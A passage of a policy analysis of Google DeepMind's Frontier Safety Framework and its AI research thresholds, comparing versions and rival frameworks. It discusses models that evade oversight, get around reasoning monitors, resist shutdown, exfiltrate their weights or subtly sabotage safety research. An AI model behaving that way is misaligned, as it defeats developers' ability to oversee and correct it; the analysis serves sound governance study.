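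The gap could be smaller or larger than this. If the same few missing skills keep AI from replacing each team, a model that acquires them might go from replacing no teams to replacing nearly all of them. If one team's work is unusually hard, the every-team reading could put the threshold many years later than the one-team reading.

Google DeepMind probably meant the every-team reading. Its reasons for the level in versions 3.0 and 3.1 are nearly identical to those in version 2.0. It argues that someone with unrestricted access to the model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in the other levels. A model that could replace one data-filtering team would not give anyone that ability. Replacing one team out of 40 is also unlikely to be enough for severe harm, the standard for every critical capability level.

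On the other hand, "any team" could mean "at least one team". Google DeepMind already had a phrase for all of the work, "the AI R&D pipeline", and chose to replace it. A cautious company might also want a warning when the first team becomes replaceable, instead of waiting for the last. The glossary that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 could have settled this, but it has no entry for "any team". Replacing "any" with "every" or "at least one" would make the meaning clear.

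The ambiguity of "any research team" matters because Google itself judges whether a model has reached the level. If a model could replace ten of 40 teams, Google could decide after seeing the result whether "any" means one team or every team. Commercial pressure would favour "every team", which would postpone the safeguards.

Even the every-team reading falls somewhat short of the full pipeline. A model might be able to replace any one team while people on the other teams still send it good data, notice its mistakes and tell it what they need, yet be unable to replace all the teams at once. Somebody also has to divide the chips among the teams and decide which projects to end, and that work may not belong to any research team.

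The phrase "focused on improving AI capabilities" narrows the level further by excluding safety researchers and possibly the engineers who keep the computing clusters running. A model could therefore reach the automation level without being able to do safety research. That would be worrying, because progress in capabilities would no longer depend on people while progress in safety still would.

One advantage of the newer wording is that it is easier to test. Google knows who is on each research team, what the team did last year and how much it spent, but nobody there can look up what the "AI R&D pipeline" costs or produces. In principle, Google could give a model the same goals and computing power as a team and compare the results.

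But the way teams work will change as they use more AI. Suppose a team of ten people hands all its coding to AI and spends its time choosing experiments. If "the work of the team" means everything the team produces, the model has already taken over a large part of it. If it means only what the people still do, every task that AI takes over drops out of the comparison, and the level becomes harder to reach as models improve. The framework sets no reference year for the teams. OpenAI avoided this problem in its thresholds by comparing with 2024.

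### The cost conditions

All four versions include a cost condition, presumably because a laboratory would not widely replace people with AI if people could do the same work much more cheaply. The condition's three wordings can give different results for the same model.

A hypothetical team of Google researchers costs $8 million a year without AI tools. With the best tools, people could do the same work for $4.5 million. A model that replaced the people completely would cost $7.5 million.

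| | Cost condition | Result for the $7.5 million replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | A fraction of human labour costs | Fails, at 94% of the cost without tools |
| Version 2.0 | Competitive with people who use AI tools | Fails on any ordinary meaning of "competitive", as it costs 67% more |
| Versions 3.0 and 3.1, if the people have no tools | Approximately comparable | Passes, as it costs 6% less |
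| Versions 3.0 and 3.1, if the people have tools | Approximately comparable | Probably fails, as it costs 67% more |

The last two rows differ because Google DeepMind removed the sentence about AI tools in version 3.0 without replacing it. That sentence had made clear in version 2.0 which comparison to use. Readers of the later versions have to guess, though $4.5 million is the more natural comparison because a real team at Google in 2026 certainly has AI tools.

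The tools make a large difference because the people can use the same model that might replace them. Each improvement in the model makes full replacement cheaper, but it also makes the team that works with the model cheaper. So version 2.0's cost condition was, in effect, met only when the people's remaining contribution was no longer worth their salaries.

This also makes it difficult to rank versions 1.0 and 2.0. If "a fraction" meant a quarter, version 1.0 would have allowed the replacement to cost $2 million and version 2.0 about $4.5 million, a much easier limit to meet. But if better tools let people do the work for $1 million, version 2.0's limit would have fallen to about $1 million, making it the stricter of the two.

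The term "all-inclusive" in version 3.0 makes the relative difference in cost between people and AI smaller, because research teams spend a lot on chips for experiments and an AI replacement would need them too. Suppose these experiments make up $3 million of each figure in the example. Without them, the AI costs three times as much as the people with tools ($4.5 million against $1.5 million), but it costs only 67% more once they are included. If a team spent nearly all its money on chips, almost any replacement would have a comparable all-inclusive cost.

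None of the cost conditions includes speed. A model that did the team's yearly work in a month for $7.5 million would be assessed the same way as one that took the whole year for the same money. The faster model would be far more dangerous, because it could do twelve years of the team's work in one. A government that had stolen the weights might also be willing to pay several times more than Google would.

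If chips became 40% cheaper, a replacement that failed the condition in one year could pass it in the next without any change in the model. In version 3.1, however, Google DeepMind bases the decision to repeat a full assessment on whether a later version of a model is more capable, not on whether it is cheaper to run.

### Role-based thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as current on 2 December 2026. Under that version, one way Anthropic's models can meet the threshold for automated AI research is by being able to completely replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

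Anthropic's wording is clearer than Google DeepMind's on two points. "Entire set" can't mean a single team, and it covers the researchers together instead of one team at a time. The factor of five also makes the question about tools less important. The $7.5 million replacement in the example would be within the limit whether the people cost $8 million (a limit of $40 million) or $4.5 million (a limit of $22.5 million). Anthropic has in effect set a demanding condition on how much work AI can do and a loose one on what it costs, which seems right for a threshold about danger.

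Anthropic also used to have a much lower role-based threshold. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatic acceleration. The current policy no longer has the entry-level threshold, though it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The entry-level threshold was hard to apply. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

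METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But even with access to extensive private data, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed. Google would face the same difficulty in judging whether a model could do the work of "any team". People who work with a model every day can disagree about whether it could do their whole job, and few companies would test this by removing the people for a year.

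Anthropic has since announced that it has met its threshold for automated AI research, through faster research rather than the replacement of its staff. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

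Expected acceleration was enough to meet Anthropic's threshold before the company had concluded that its models could replace all its researchers. A Google model could likewise reach the acceleration level without reaching the automation level, but only once the acceleration had happened.

OpenAI's role-based thresholds are in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. In a separate May 2026 document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI also applied the framework in a post about a model for which it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, and there it named self-improvement among the capabilities the framework covers.

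The High threshold for self-improvement describes researchers gaining an assistant, not being replaced. The leading indicator for the Critical threshold is an AI agent that outperforms human scientists. That is closer to Google's automation level, but it concerns how good the research is, not whether AI can do all of it.

| | Role that AI has to fill | How much of the work | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
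| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Researchers improving AI capabilities at Google | All the work of "any team" | Approximately comparable, all costs included |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Research Scientists and Research Engineers at Anthropic | All the work of the entire set | Within a factor of five |
| OpenAI, High | Mid-career research engineer | An assistant for every researcher | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Research scientist | Better research than human scientists do | None |

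Suppose a model could do everything that a company's AI researchers do, and do it better, but cost four times as much as they do. It would meet Anthropic's threshold and show OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical. Google's automation level, however, requires "approximately comparable" costs. On the ordinary meaning of that phrase, the model would not reach the level until it became cheaper to run.

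## The harms the levels guard against and their place in the framework

AI research does not harm anyone directly, so Google DeepMind has to explain how it could lead to severe harm. That explanation has changed with every version of the framework, and the company has twice moved the two levels to a different part of it.

| Version | Where the research levels belong | Main reason for them | Treatment of misalignment |
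|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Misuse | Malicious actors could build powerful AI | Left to future work |
| 2.0 | Misuse | The same, plus progress at "potentially destabilizing levels" | Exploratory section with two levels |
| 3.0 | A category of their own | Society could become less able to manage AI risks | Exploratory section with two levels |
| 3.1 | A joint domain with misalignment | Misalignment, misuse and structural risks could become severe | One tracked capability level |

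Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Structural risks arise from the way people, companies and AI systems interact, without any one of them being at fault.

### Misuse in version 1.0

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind justified both research levels by the danger that misuse could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. For the acceleration level, the concern was that Google would mismanage the model and malicious actors would use it to speed up their own AI development and obtain a cutting-edge system. Even then, the added danger depended on AI having reached capabilities like those in the framework's other domains, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

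The automation level did not depend on that last condition, because anyone with enough computing power could soon use the model to develop the missing capabilities.

The path to harm at the acceleration level is more plausible for a rival state than for a terrorist cell. A small group would still need chips, data and engineers, and even after tripling its pace, a very slow laboratory might build models far worse than those anyone can already download.

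An early commentator on version 1.0 welcomed AI research as a domain, especially if the framework's Autonomy domain did not already cover it. But they found the acceleration level an odd fit for misuse, because the "misuse" would be helping the wrong people with their research, and Google would have ordinary business reasons to keep such a model to itself. The commentator also objected that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous before anyone had released or stolen it. Version 1.0 did not address this because Google DeepMind had left the danger of AI systems acting against people to future work.

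### The old Autonomy domain

The Autonomy domain of version 1.0 dealt with misuse rather than research. It covered models that could act flexibly and use tools over long periods in many fields. Google DeepMind worried that if a model could pay for and run copies of itself, someone could put it to work on almost any harmful project, and a lack of money or staff would not limit the damage.

This ability differs from the automated research that version 2.0 called "autonomy level 1". A model might earn money online and rent servers for its copies without being able to improve a training method. Another might do all of Google's AI research as long as Google supplied the chips and paid for the electricity.

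Google DeepMind said in a footnote to version 2.0 that it had removed the Autonomy domain because its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. It added that its threat analysis for misuse suggested that a model that reached the Autonomy threshold needed no extra deployment safeguards and only moderate protection against theft.

The point about misalignment is only partly convincing, because the new section had thresholds for a model's ability to escape oversight but none for its ability to support itself afterwards. No later version has a level for self-copying either, though Google DeepMind notes in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that protecting the weights of models at the research levels also guards against a model exfiltrating its own weights.

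### Destabilizing progress in version 2.0

In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind still listed AI research under misuse, next to weapons and hacking. But its description of the domain now included AI progress at "potentially destabilizing levels", and it warned that research capabilities could eventually worsen the dangers in other domains.

This fit poorly in a misuse category. If several companies' models improved faster than governments could respond, the result could be destabilizing even without theft or misuse.

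Securing a model's weights prevents theft, and refusing dangerous requests stops some customers from misusing the model, but neither slows a laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one. Google DeepMind partly acknowledged this problem in its list of future work, where it wrote that the research levels might require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that safety measures and social institutions could keep adapting as AI development accelerated. The company said it was researching suitable responses.

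Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such passage. They still have the same two kinds of safeguards, but Google DeepMind has extended the deployment safeguards to some uses of a model inside the company.

Version 2.0 also had an exploratory section on "deceptive alignment", which Google DeepMind defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Google DeepMind (2025) called its approach "industry leading" when it announced the new version. The section had two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about how to achieve a goal, including how to get around people who stand in the way:

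- At level 1, a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.
- At level 2, Google cannot detect or rule out this danger even while it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

The section did not connect these levels with AI research, even though a model that ran a laboratory's experiments and wrote its training code would have unusually good opportunities to undermine control.

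### A separate category in version 3.0

In version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind moved the research levels out of misuse and into their own category. Its general reason was that research capabilities, if Google managed them badly, could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

The company also described more specific dangers. Skill at AI research could indicate that a model was better able to undermine human control. Such a model would also be so useful that companies would have an incentive to deploy it more widely, which would increase the risk. The company was still concerned that outsiders could use the model to build or spread powerful AI, but this was now one danger among several.

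A small addition to the reasons for the automation level supports the same conclusion. In version 2.0, the danger was that "an actor" with enough computing power could quickly reach far stronger capabilities. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind changed "an actor" to "an actor (or AI systems)". The danger no longer required a human thief, because the model itself might use the computing power to develop something stronger.

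Flynn and colleagues gave two reasons for also treating the research levels as a misalignment risk. A model with these capabilities might take "undirected action", meaning action nobody told it to take, and companies would probably use such models to develop and deploy AI. A misaligned research model could mislead its users, as a misaligned chatbot can, and could also leave a flaw in the tests for the next model.

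Version 3.0 required Google to also consider misalignment when deciding whether the risk from a model at a research level was acceptable. It barely changed the definitions of the instrumental reasoning levels, which were already in version 2.0. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) nevertheless presented the danger that a model might stop people from shutting it down or modifying it as one of the new threats in version 3.0.

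The instrumental reasoning levels had no such conditions, and Google DeepMind called them "illustrative only". It had also become less confident in the proposed safeguard, automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In version 2.0, it believed this was effective at level 1, but by version 3.0 it described it as "one possible mitigation".

### The tiers of version 3.1

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind combined AI research and misalignment into a single domain with two tiers. The lower tier is a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness, at which misalignment risks may begin to arise. The acceleration and automation levels form the upper tier, at which misalignment, misuse and structural risks may all become severe.

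Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, such as the fact that nobody reads a particular log. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the tracked level when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

This is almost word for word the old instrumental reasoning level 1. Level 2 has no successor.

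| What the model can do | Versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly undermine control if Google adds no safeguards | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Stealth and situational awareness tracked level |
| Possibly undermine control even while Google monitors its reasoning | Instrumental reasoning level 2 | No separate threshold |
| Greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research | Critical capability levels, separate from misalignment | Critical capability levels in the joint domain |

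Under the cautious "cannot rule out" standard, a model counts as having reached the stealth level if Google's tests are inconclusive. Inconclusive tests would not be enough for the research levels, which a model reaches only if it has accelerated progress or can do a team's work.

Stealth formally moved down from a critical level to a tracked one, which is for harm that is significant but not severe. It seems strange to put the loss of human control in that class. The most sensible reading is that a model that can hide has limited means of doing damage unless it can also build AI systems.

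The change made the rules stricter because the tracked level has conditions for acceptable risk, which Google DeepMind had not set for the exploratory levels. The GovAI review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* singled out tracked levels as an improvement but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

Without level 2, a model that is mediocre at AI research but can plan around a monitor that reads its reasoning would reach only the tracked level. So would a model that the same monitor catches every time. Google can consider the difference when it assesses the remaining risk, but no threshold requires it to treat the first model as a severe danger.

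That gap is becoming more important. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while people can read and trust that reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan saw a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, adds that they thought the industry could keep building stronger models if it designed them to remain transparent.

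### From faster research to severe harm

The framework covers the path from faster research to severe harm in a few sentences. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's thinking at much greater length. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Put together, their argument has five steps:

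1. AI systems do much the same kinds of research that people do. They don't need any exotic ability, such as editing their own weights.
2. The research makes AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up research again.
3. Progress becomes faster by the calendar, leaving people less time to notice new dangers and respond.
4. Models gain dangerous capabilities before anyone has developed safeguards for them.
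5. Severe harm follows through misuse, misalignment or structural failure.

Step 2 is uncertain if it means runaway growth. In Shah and colleagues' economic model, the outcome depends on the returns to research, which are the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth is hyperbolic when the returns are above one. This is the same as the earlier condition that *a* must be larger than *b*.

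The best data come from computer chess, for which a cited study by Erdil and colleagues estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is only about 1.1 standard errors below one, so chance could easily explain the difference. For four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above one, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

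The economic model also errs in both directions. It omits the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too easy, and it assumes nobody buys more chips, which makes growth look too hard. Shah and colleagues conclude only that hyperbolic growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

The rest of the argument does not depend on runaway growth, however, because Step 3 follows from any large acceleration. If progress doubles in speed and stays at that speed, a danger that would have been two years away arrives in one.

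Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, so they do not expect AI to leap ahead without warning. But once AI supplies the research effort, that effort can grow very quickly. At ten times the usual pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Capabilities would still rise steadily relative to the inputs, but they would appear to jump to anyone who checked only once a year.

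### Whether safety can keep pace

Step 4 is the weakest, because AI can also speed up safety research. If protection improves as fast as capability, faster progress is not necessarily more dangerous.

In the near term, Shah and colleagues expect AI to help with tasks such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and reward modelling (building the signals used to train a model towards good behaviour). Capability and safety research both involve these tasks, so they expect AI to accelerate both at roughly similar rates. They find it hard to predict which will benefit more in the longer term. If capability research benefits more, they suggest investing more in AI for safety, but they leave the details to future work.

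There are good reasons to doubt that safety research will keep pace with capabilities research. A better training method usually raises test scores, but it's harder to tell whether a safety method has worked, especially on a model that may be hiding something. Even if both kinds of research have similar tools, a company may give one more chips than the other.

The bigger problem is that much of the protection against AI happens outside laboratories. Hospitals have to update their computers, regulators have to write rules, and factories have to make vaccines. Faster AI research does not automatically speed up any of this.

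For example, suppose a laboratory sees a dangerous capability coming 12 months in advance. Its researchers need six months to develop a defence, and the rest of society needs three months to adopt it. Suppose AI then speeds up capability research and safety research by the same factor, but adoption still takes three months.

| Speed of both kinds of research | Warning time | Time to develop and adopt the defence | Result |
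|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | 9 months | Ready 3 months early |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | Ready just in time |
| 4 times | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 weeks too late |

Safety research keeps up fully in every row, yet at four times the normal speed the defence still comes too late. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever part of the response does not speed up. This delay is a better argument for the research levels than a claim that safety researchers are bound to fall behind.

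AI could also speed up adoption, for example by finding and repairing software flaws automatically. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends less protection against theft at the cyber level than at the research levels, partly because automated defence could offset some of the harm.

Companies can also delay releasing a model. If Google kept a model from the public until the defence was in place, the six-week gap in the example would not expose anyone to misuse of that model. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in September 2026 that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety, 凤凰网 reported. He also thought it worth considering a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models without stopping research entirely.

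Waiting does little about the risks from a model that Google's own researchers are already using, and it protects the public only if other companies wait too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that restraint by some developers may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead. Whether step 4 happens therefore depends on competition as well as technology.

### Sabotage and structural harm

Step 5 also has the unresolved problem that a misaligned model could sabotage the research it does. Shah and colleagues recognise this and at first treat it like any other misalignment risk. They would train the model to share its developers' goals, and also monitor and restrict it in case the training fails.

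The same paper later explains why monitoring and restrictions may not be enough for safety research. It predicts that AI systems may eventually do most of the work of making their successors safe. A monitor might stop a misaligned model from stealing data or attacking a computer, but it can't make the model try its best. Subtle sabotage would also be hard to find in new research, because nobody would know the right answer. The plan in step 4 for keeping safety research up to speed therefore depends on the AI systems that do the research already being trustworthy.

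Structural risks are further from a solution. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which one company cannot create alone. Their examples include AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities until people have lost control, and AI upsetting the balance of power between countries. A year later, Google DeepMind listed structural risks in version 3.1 among the dangers that the research levels mark. Its safeguards for those levels still consist of protecting the weights and controlling how people and models use them.

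## What reaching a level obliges Google to do

Since 2024, Google DeepMind has become more specific about how well Google should protect a model at one of the research levels and which uses of the model need approval. It has also removed its language about pausing.

| Version | Recommended security for acceleration and automation | Uses that need a safety case | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Five levels described, none assigned | None assigned | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
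| 2.0 | Levels 3 and 4 | General release | A response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 | Levels 3 and 4 | External and large-scale internal use | No passage |
| 3.1 | Levels 3 and 4 | External and high-risk internal use | No passage |

### Protecting the weights

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described five levels of security but did not say which one a model at either research capability level would need. It planned to match protections to capability levels later. Security level 0 was ordinary industry practice. At security level 4, people generally could not access the weights even with a colleague's approval, and the model ran on dedicated, specially protected hardware.

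It did so in version 2.0, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation that has studied how to prevent the theft of model weights. For the research levels, it recommended level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, and these recommendations have not changed since.

Version 1.0 numbered its security levels differently. Its level 3 was roughly RAND's level 4, and its level 4 was roughly RAND's level 5. The automation level therefore calls for about the second-strongest protection in version 1.0. At that level, developers could reach the weights only through hardened workstations that logged their activity.

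RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system should be able to resist. A level 2 system should usually stop attackers no more capable than one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000 to spend, according to RAND's definition as cited in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

Google DeepMind gives examples of security measures for the higher levels. Level 3 may include preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone, hardening the computer systems and stopping data from leaving them. Level 4 may add isolating the weights, securing data centres more tightly and leaving attackers fewer ways in. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, criticised version 3.0 for not specifying the measures at each level. Google DeepMind didn't specify them because it expects them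 to change a lot as security research advances. That reason is fair, but without specified measures, outsiders can't easily check whether Google has reached level 3.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the five thresholds:

| Threshold | Security level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
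| Cyber attacks | 2+ | Defenders can use AI too, and stronger security would slow innovation |
| Manipulation | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Acceleration | 3 | A theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
| Automation | 4 | There may be no effective defence against what a thief could build |

This ranking reflects who would benefit from stealing each model and whether they could, rather than how deadly the model could be. A stolen model that can help make weapons could help someone kill many people, but Google DeepMind expects it to be most useful to groups without the skills to break into Google. A model that automates AI research would be valuable to anyone with enough chips, including governments with skilled hackers.

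In version 3.1, Google DeepMind narrowed the gap between the thresholds by raising the three misuse thresholds from security level 2 to "2+". The new level adds protections, such as background checks and a security team on call around the clock, against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The research thresholds also gain these protections, because level 3 now builds on level 2+.

### Why acceleration gets less protection than automation

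Google DeepMind first explained in version 3.0 why it did not recommend security level 4 for both research levels. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into people's workflows, "rather than the model alone". A thief with only the weights would get less of the benefit, so security that would substantially slow Google's own research is harder to justify.

This argument assumes that the thief takes the weights without the surrounding software. But someone who could copy the weights from Google's computers might be able to copy the software too, and a rival laboratory could rebuild some of it. If the software matters so much, Google should protect it as carefully as the model, but the framework's security levels concern the weights.

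The argument is stronger as a contrast with the automation level. A model at that level can do a whole team's work, so it could help the thief rebuild whatever was missing.

### The safety case and its review

For deployment, Google DeepMind has set out a process instead of a scale. In version 3.1, it works as follows for a model at either research level:

1. Google develops safeguards. These may include limiting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave as intended.
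2. Staff test whether outsiders, or the model itself, could get around the safeguards. They can also consider how widely Google will deploy the model and how often similar models have misbehaved.
3. Google assesses the remaining risk and adds a safety case, its argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.
4. A governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The deployment can begin only after it has approved.
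5. Google may revise the assessment later if incidents or monitoring bring new information. Material changes to the safety case go back for review.

Version 1.0 set a stricter standard for safety cases, although Google DeepMind never assigned that standard to a threshold. At the second-highest deployment level, the company would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, to keep incidents below a number chosen in advance. Before deployment, a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had to show that the safeguards met the target. Since version 2.0, a governance body has instead had to find the case adequate or the risk acceptable.

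The current rules also allow a safety case to rely partly on a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to misbehave. In version 2.0, which AGORA reproduces, Google DeepMind expected future safety cases about deceptive models to show that deployment would be safe "even if the model were trying" to undermine human control. The earlier standard is harder to meet but safer, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

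Google DeepMind has loosened its language about updating the safety case after a release. In version 2.0, it wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through further red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### Use inside Google

In version 2.0, Google needed an approved safety case only for a general release. It could have used thousands of copies of a model at the automation level for its own research without one, though the security recommendation would still have applied.

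This was a serious gap, because Google's own use of a model can cause the harms the research levels guard against, even if no customer has access to it. For weapons and hacking, most of the danger comes from outsiders, and Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk from its own staff.

Google DeepMind closed much of the gap in version 3.0 by requiring an approved safety case for "large scale internal deployments" too. In version 3.1, it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which it defines as use by employees that could enable severe threat scenarios. One of its two examples is automating machine learning research and development.

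The new wording matches the risk more closely. Suppose 20 researchers let a model design and run training experiments, while 50,000 other employees use it to summarise documents. Google could have argued under version 3.0 that the researchers' project was too small to need a review. Version 3.1 clearly requires a review for that project, but probably not for the summaries.

The deployment conditions do not apply to "further development". Google can keep training a model that has reached the automation level without first writing a safety case, as long as it considers the weights secure. Some exemption makes sense, since Google has to train the model further to make it safer and run it to test the safeguards.

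The exemption is harder to apply when a model helps train its own next version, for example by writing the training data and grading the answers. This is further development of the model, but it also automates AI research, which version 3.1 lists as an example of high-risk use. The framework does not settle which rule applies. It would be safer to require the review whenever a model does a substantial part of the research, whichever model the research is meant to improve.

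A model reaches the acceleration level only after it has sped up AI progress, so the use that most needs a review will usually have begun before the rule requires one. Google could review that use once it has an alert, and the framework allows it to apply safeguards early "where appropriate".

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers part of this gap. If a model has reached it, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These requirements would not apply to a model that is good at research but has not reached the stealth and situational awareness level.

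### Pausing

The stated purpose of the hold in version 1.0 was to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level without suitable security or went into use at that level without suitable safeguards.

Even so, the promise to stop was conditional. One of the alternatives was to run more precise tests, which might show that the model was further from the level than it had seemed.

Google DeepMind first softened this language and then dropped it. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still imply a pause in deployment, however, because a governance body must approve external releases and the covered internal uses before they can take place.

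The rule for development is less clear. A model at a research level is acceptable for further development "if" Google has applied the recommended security or judges its existing security adequate. Google DeepMind does not say that Google would otherwise stop training, though that is the obvious implication. Google could instead move the model to more secure computers and continue.

Version 3.1 tightened these conditions slightly. Version 3.0 introduced them with "if, for example", which left room to accept a model on other grounds. Google DeepMind removed "for example" in version 3.1. It also stopped claiming that the process would "reliably" prevent the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, and now says only that the process can prevent it.

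Google can still choose to hold a model back. Digital Journal reported that it kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. But such a choice does not show what Google would do if a model reached a research level before safeguards were ready.

### Ways around the recommended security

Levels 3 and 4 are recommendations for the whole AI industry. Google DeepMind gives itself several ways to accept a model that has less protection:

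- Google can judge its security adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
- It can decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.
- It can lower the recommendation itself if its understanding of the risks changes, for example if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

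For the automation level, Google DeepMind adds that the whole field "must" adopt level 4. It does not say whether Google will adopt level 4 alone or wait for the others.

The comparison with other models is the easiest of these exceptions to use, because Google DeepMind does not say which models it would compare with. If one rival kept a similar model at security level 4 and another kept one at level 2, Google could choose level 2 and still satisfy the wording. If every company had such a rule, each could cite the others' poor security to justify its own.

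This exception has also become broader. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind would consider lowering its recommendation for a model that resembled widely available ones, but only if those models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the example has required only that the other models be public and have weaker security.

Open release is the strangest way out of the security requirement for the research levels, because it would give everyone the weights that security level 3 or 4 is supposed to protect. Google would still have to meet the separate deployment condition, which would be very difficult because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards on which the safety case depended.

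On deployment, Google DeepMind is stricter about comparisons with other models. For weapons or hacking capabilities, Google can argue that a release adds little risk because similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. The deployment conditions for the research levels do not list the availability of such models as a consideration.

### Google DeepMind's case for flexibility

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for not making firmer promises. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had designed the framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". In the framework, it says that the science of assessing these risks is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It therefore weighs each safeguard's effects against the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

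This is a reasonable argument against fixing every measure years in advance, since protection that suits one model could be useless or needlessly expensive for another. It is a weaker reason to leave open what Google will do if the safeguards are inadequate, because Google could promise to stop in that case without deciding now which safeguards would be adequate.

The company's other reason is that strong security does little good if only one company has it, because a thief who cannot steal Google's model may steal an equally good one from another developer.

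For example, suppose four companies have models at the automation level, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. Strong security reduces a company's chance to 2%.

| Companies with strong security | Chance that thieves get at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Google alone | 50% |
| All four | 8% |

These invented numbers support Google DeepMind's view that the benefit depends mostly on what other companies do. But if Google reached the automation level first, no other company would have an equivalent model to steal, and strong security at Google alone would cut the chance of a theft from 20% to 2%. The argument for acting together is therefore weakest for the first company to reach the level, whose security also matters most.

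### What outside reviewers make of the commitments

Google decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI review, welcomed the stronger protection against insiders but found that outside accountability was limited. The framework does not explain when outside experts would be involved, what they would do or what information they would receive. The review suggested that Google DeepMind publish regular risk reports, as Anthropic does.

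The framework also does not firmly require Google to tell the public that a model has reached a level. If the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. This could include test results and plans for safeguards. This aim would not cover a model whose risks Google considers under control.

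The most detailed outside rating comes from Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, in a study published in December 2025 and later revised. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

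One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. A firm commitment received a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something.

| | Google DeepMind | Median of the twelve companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% |
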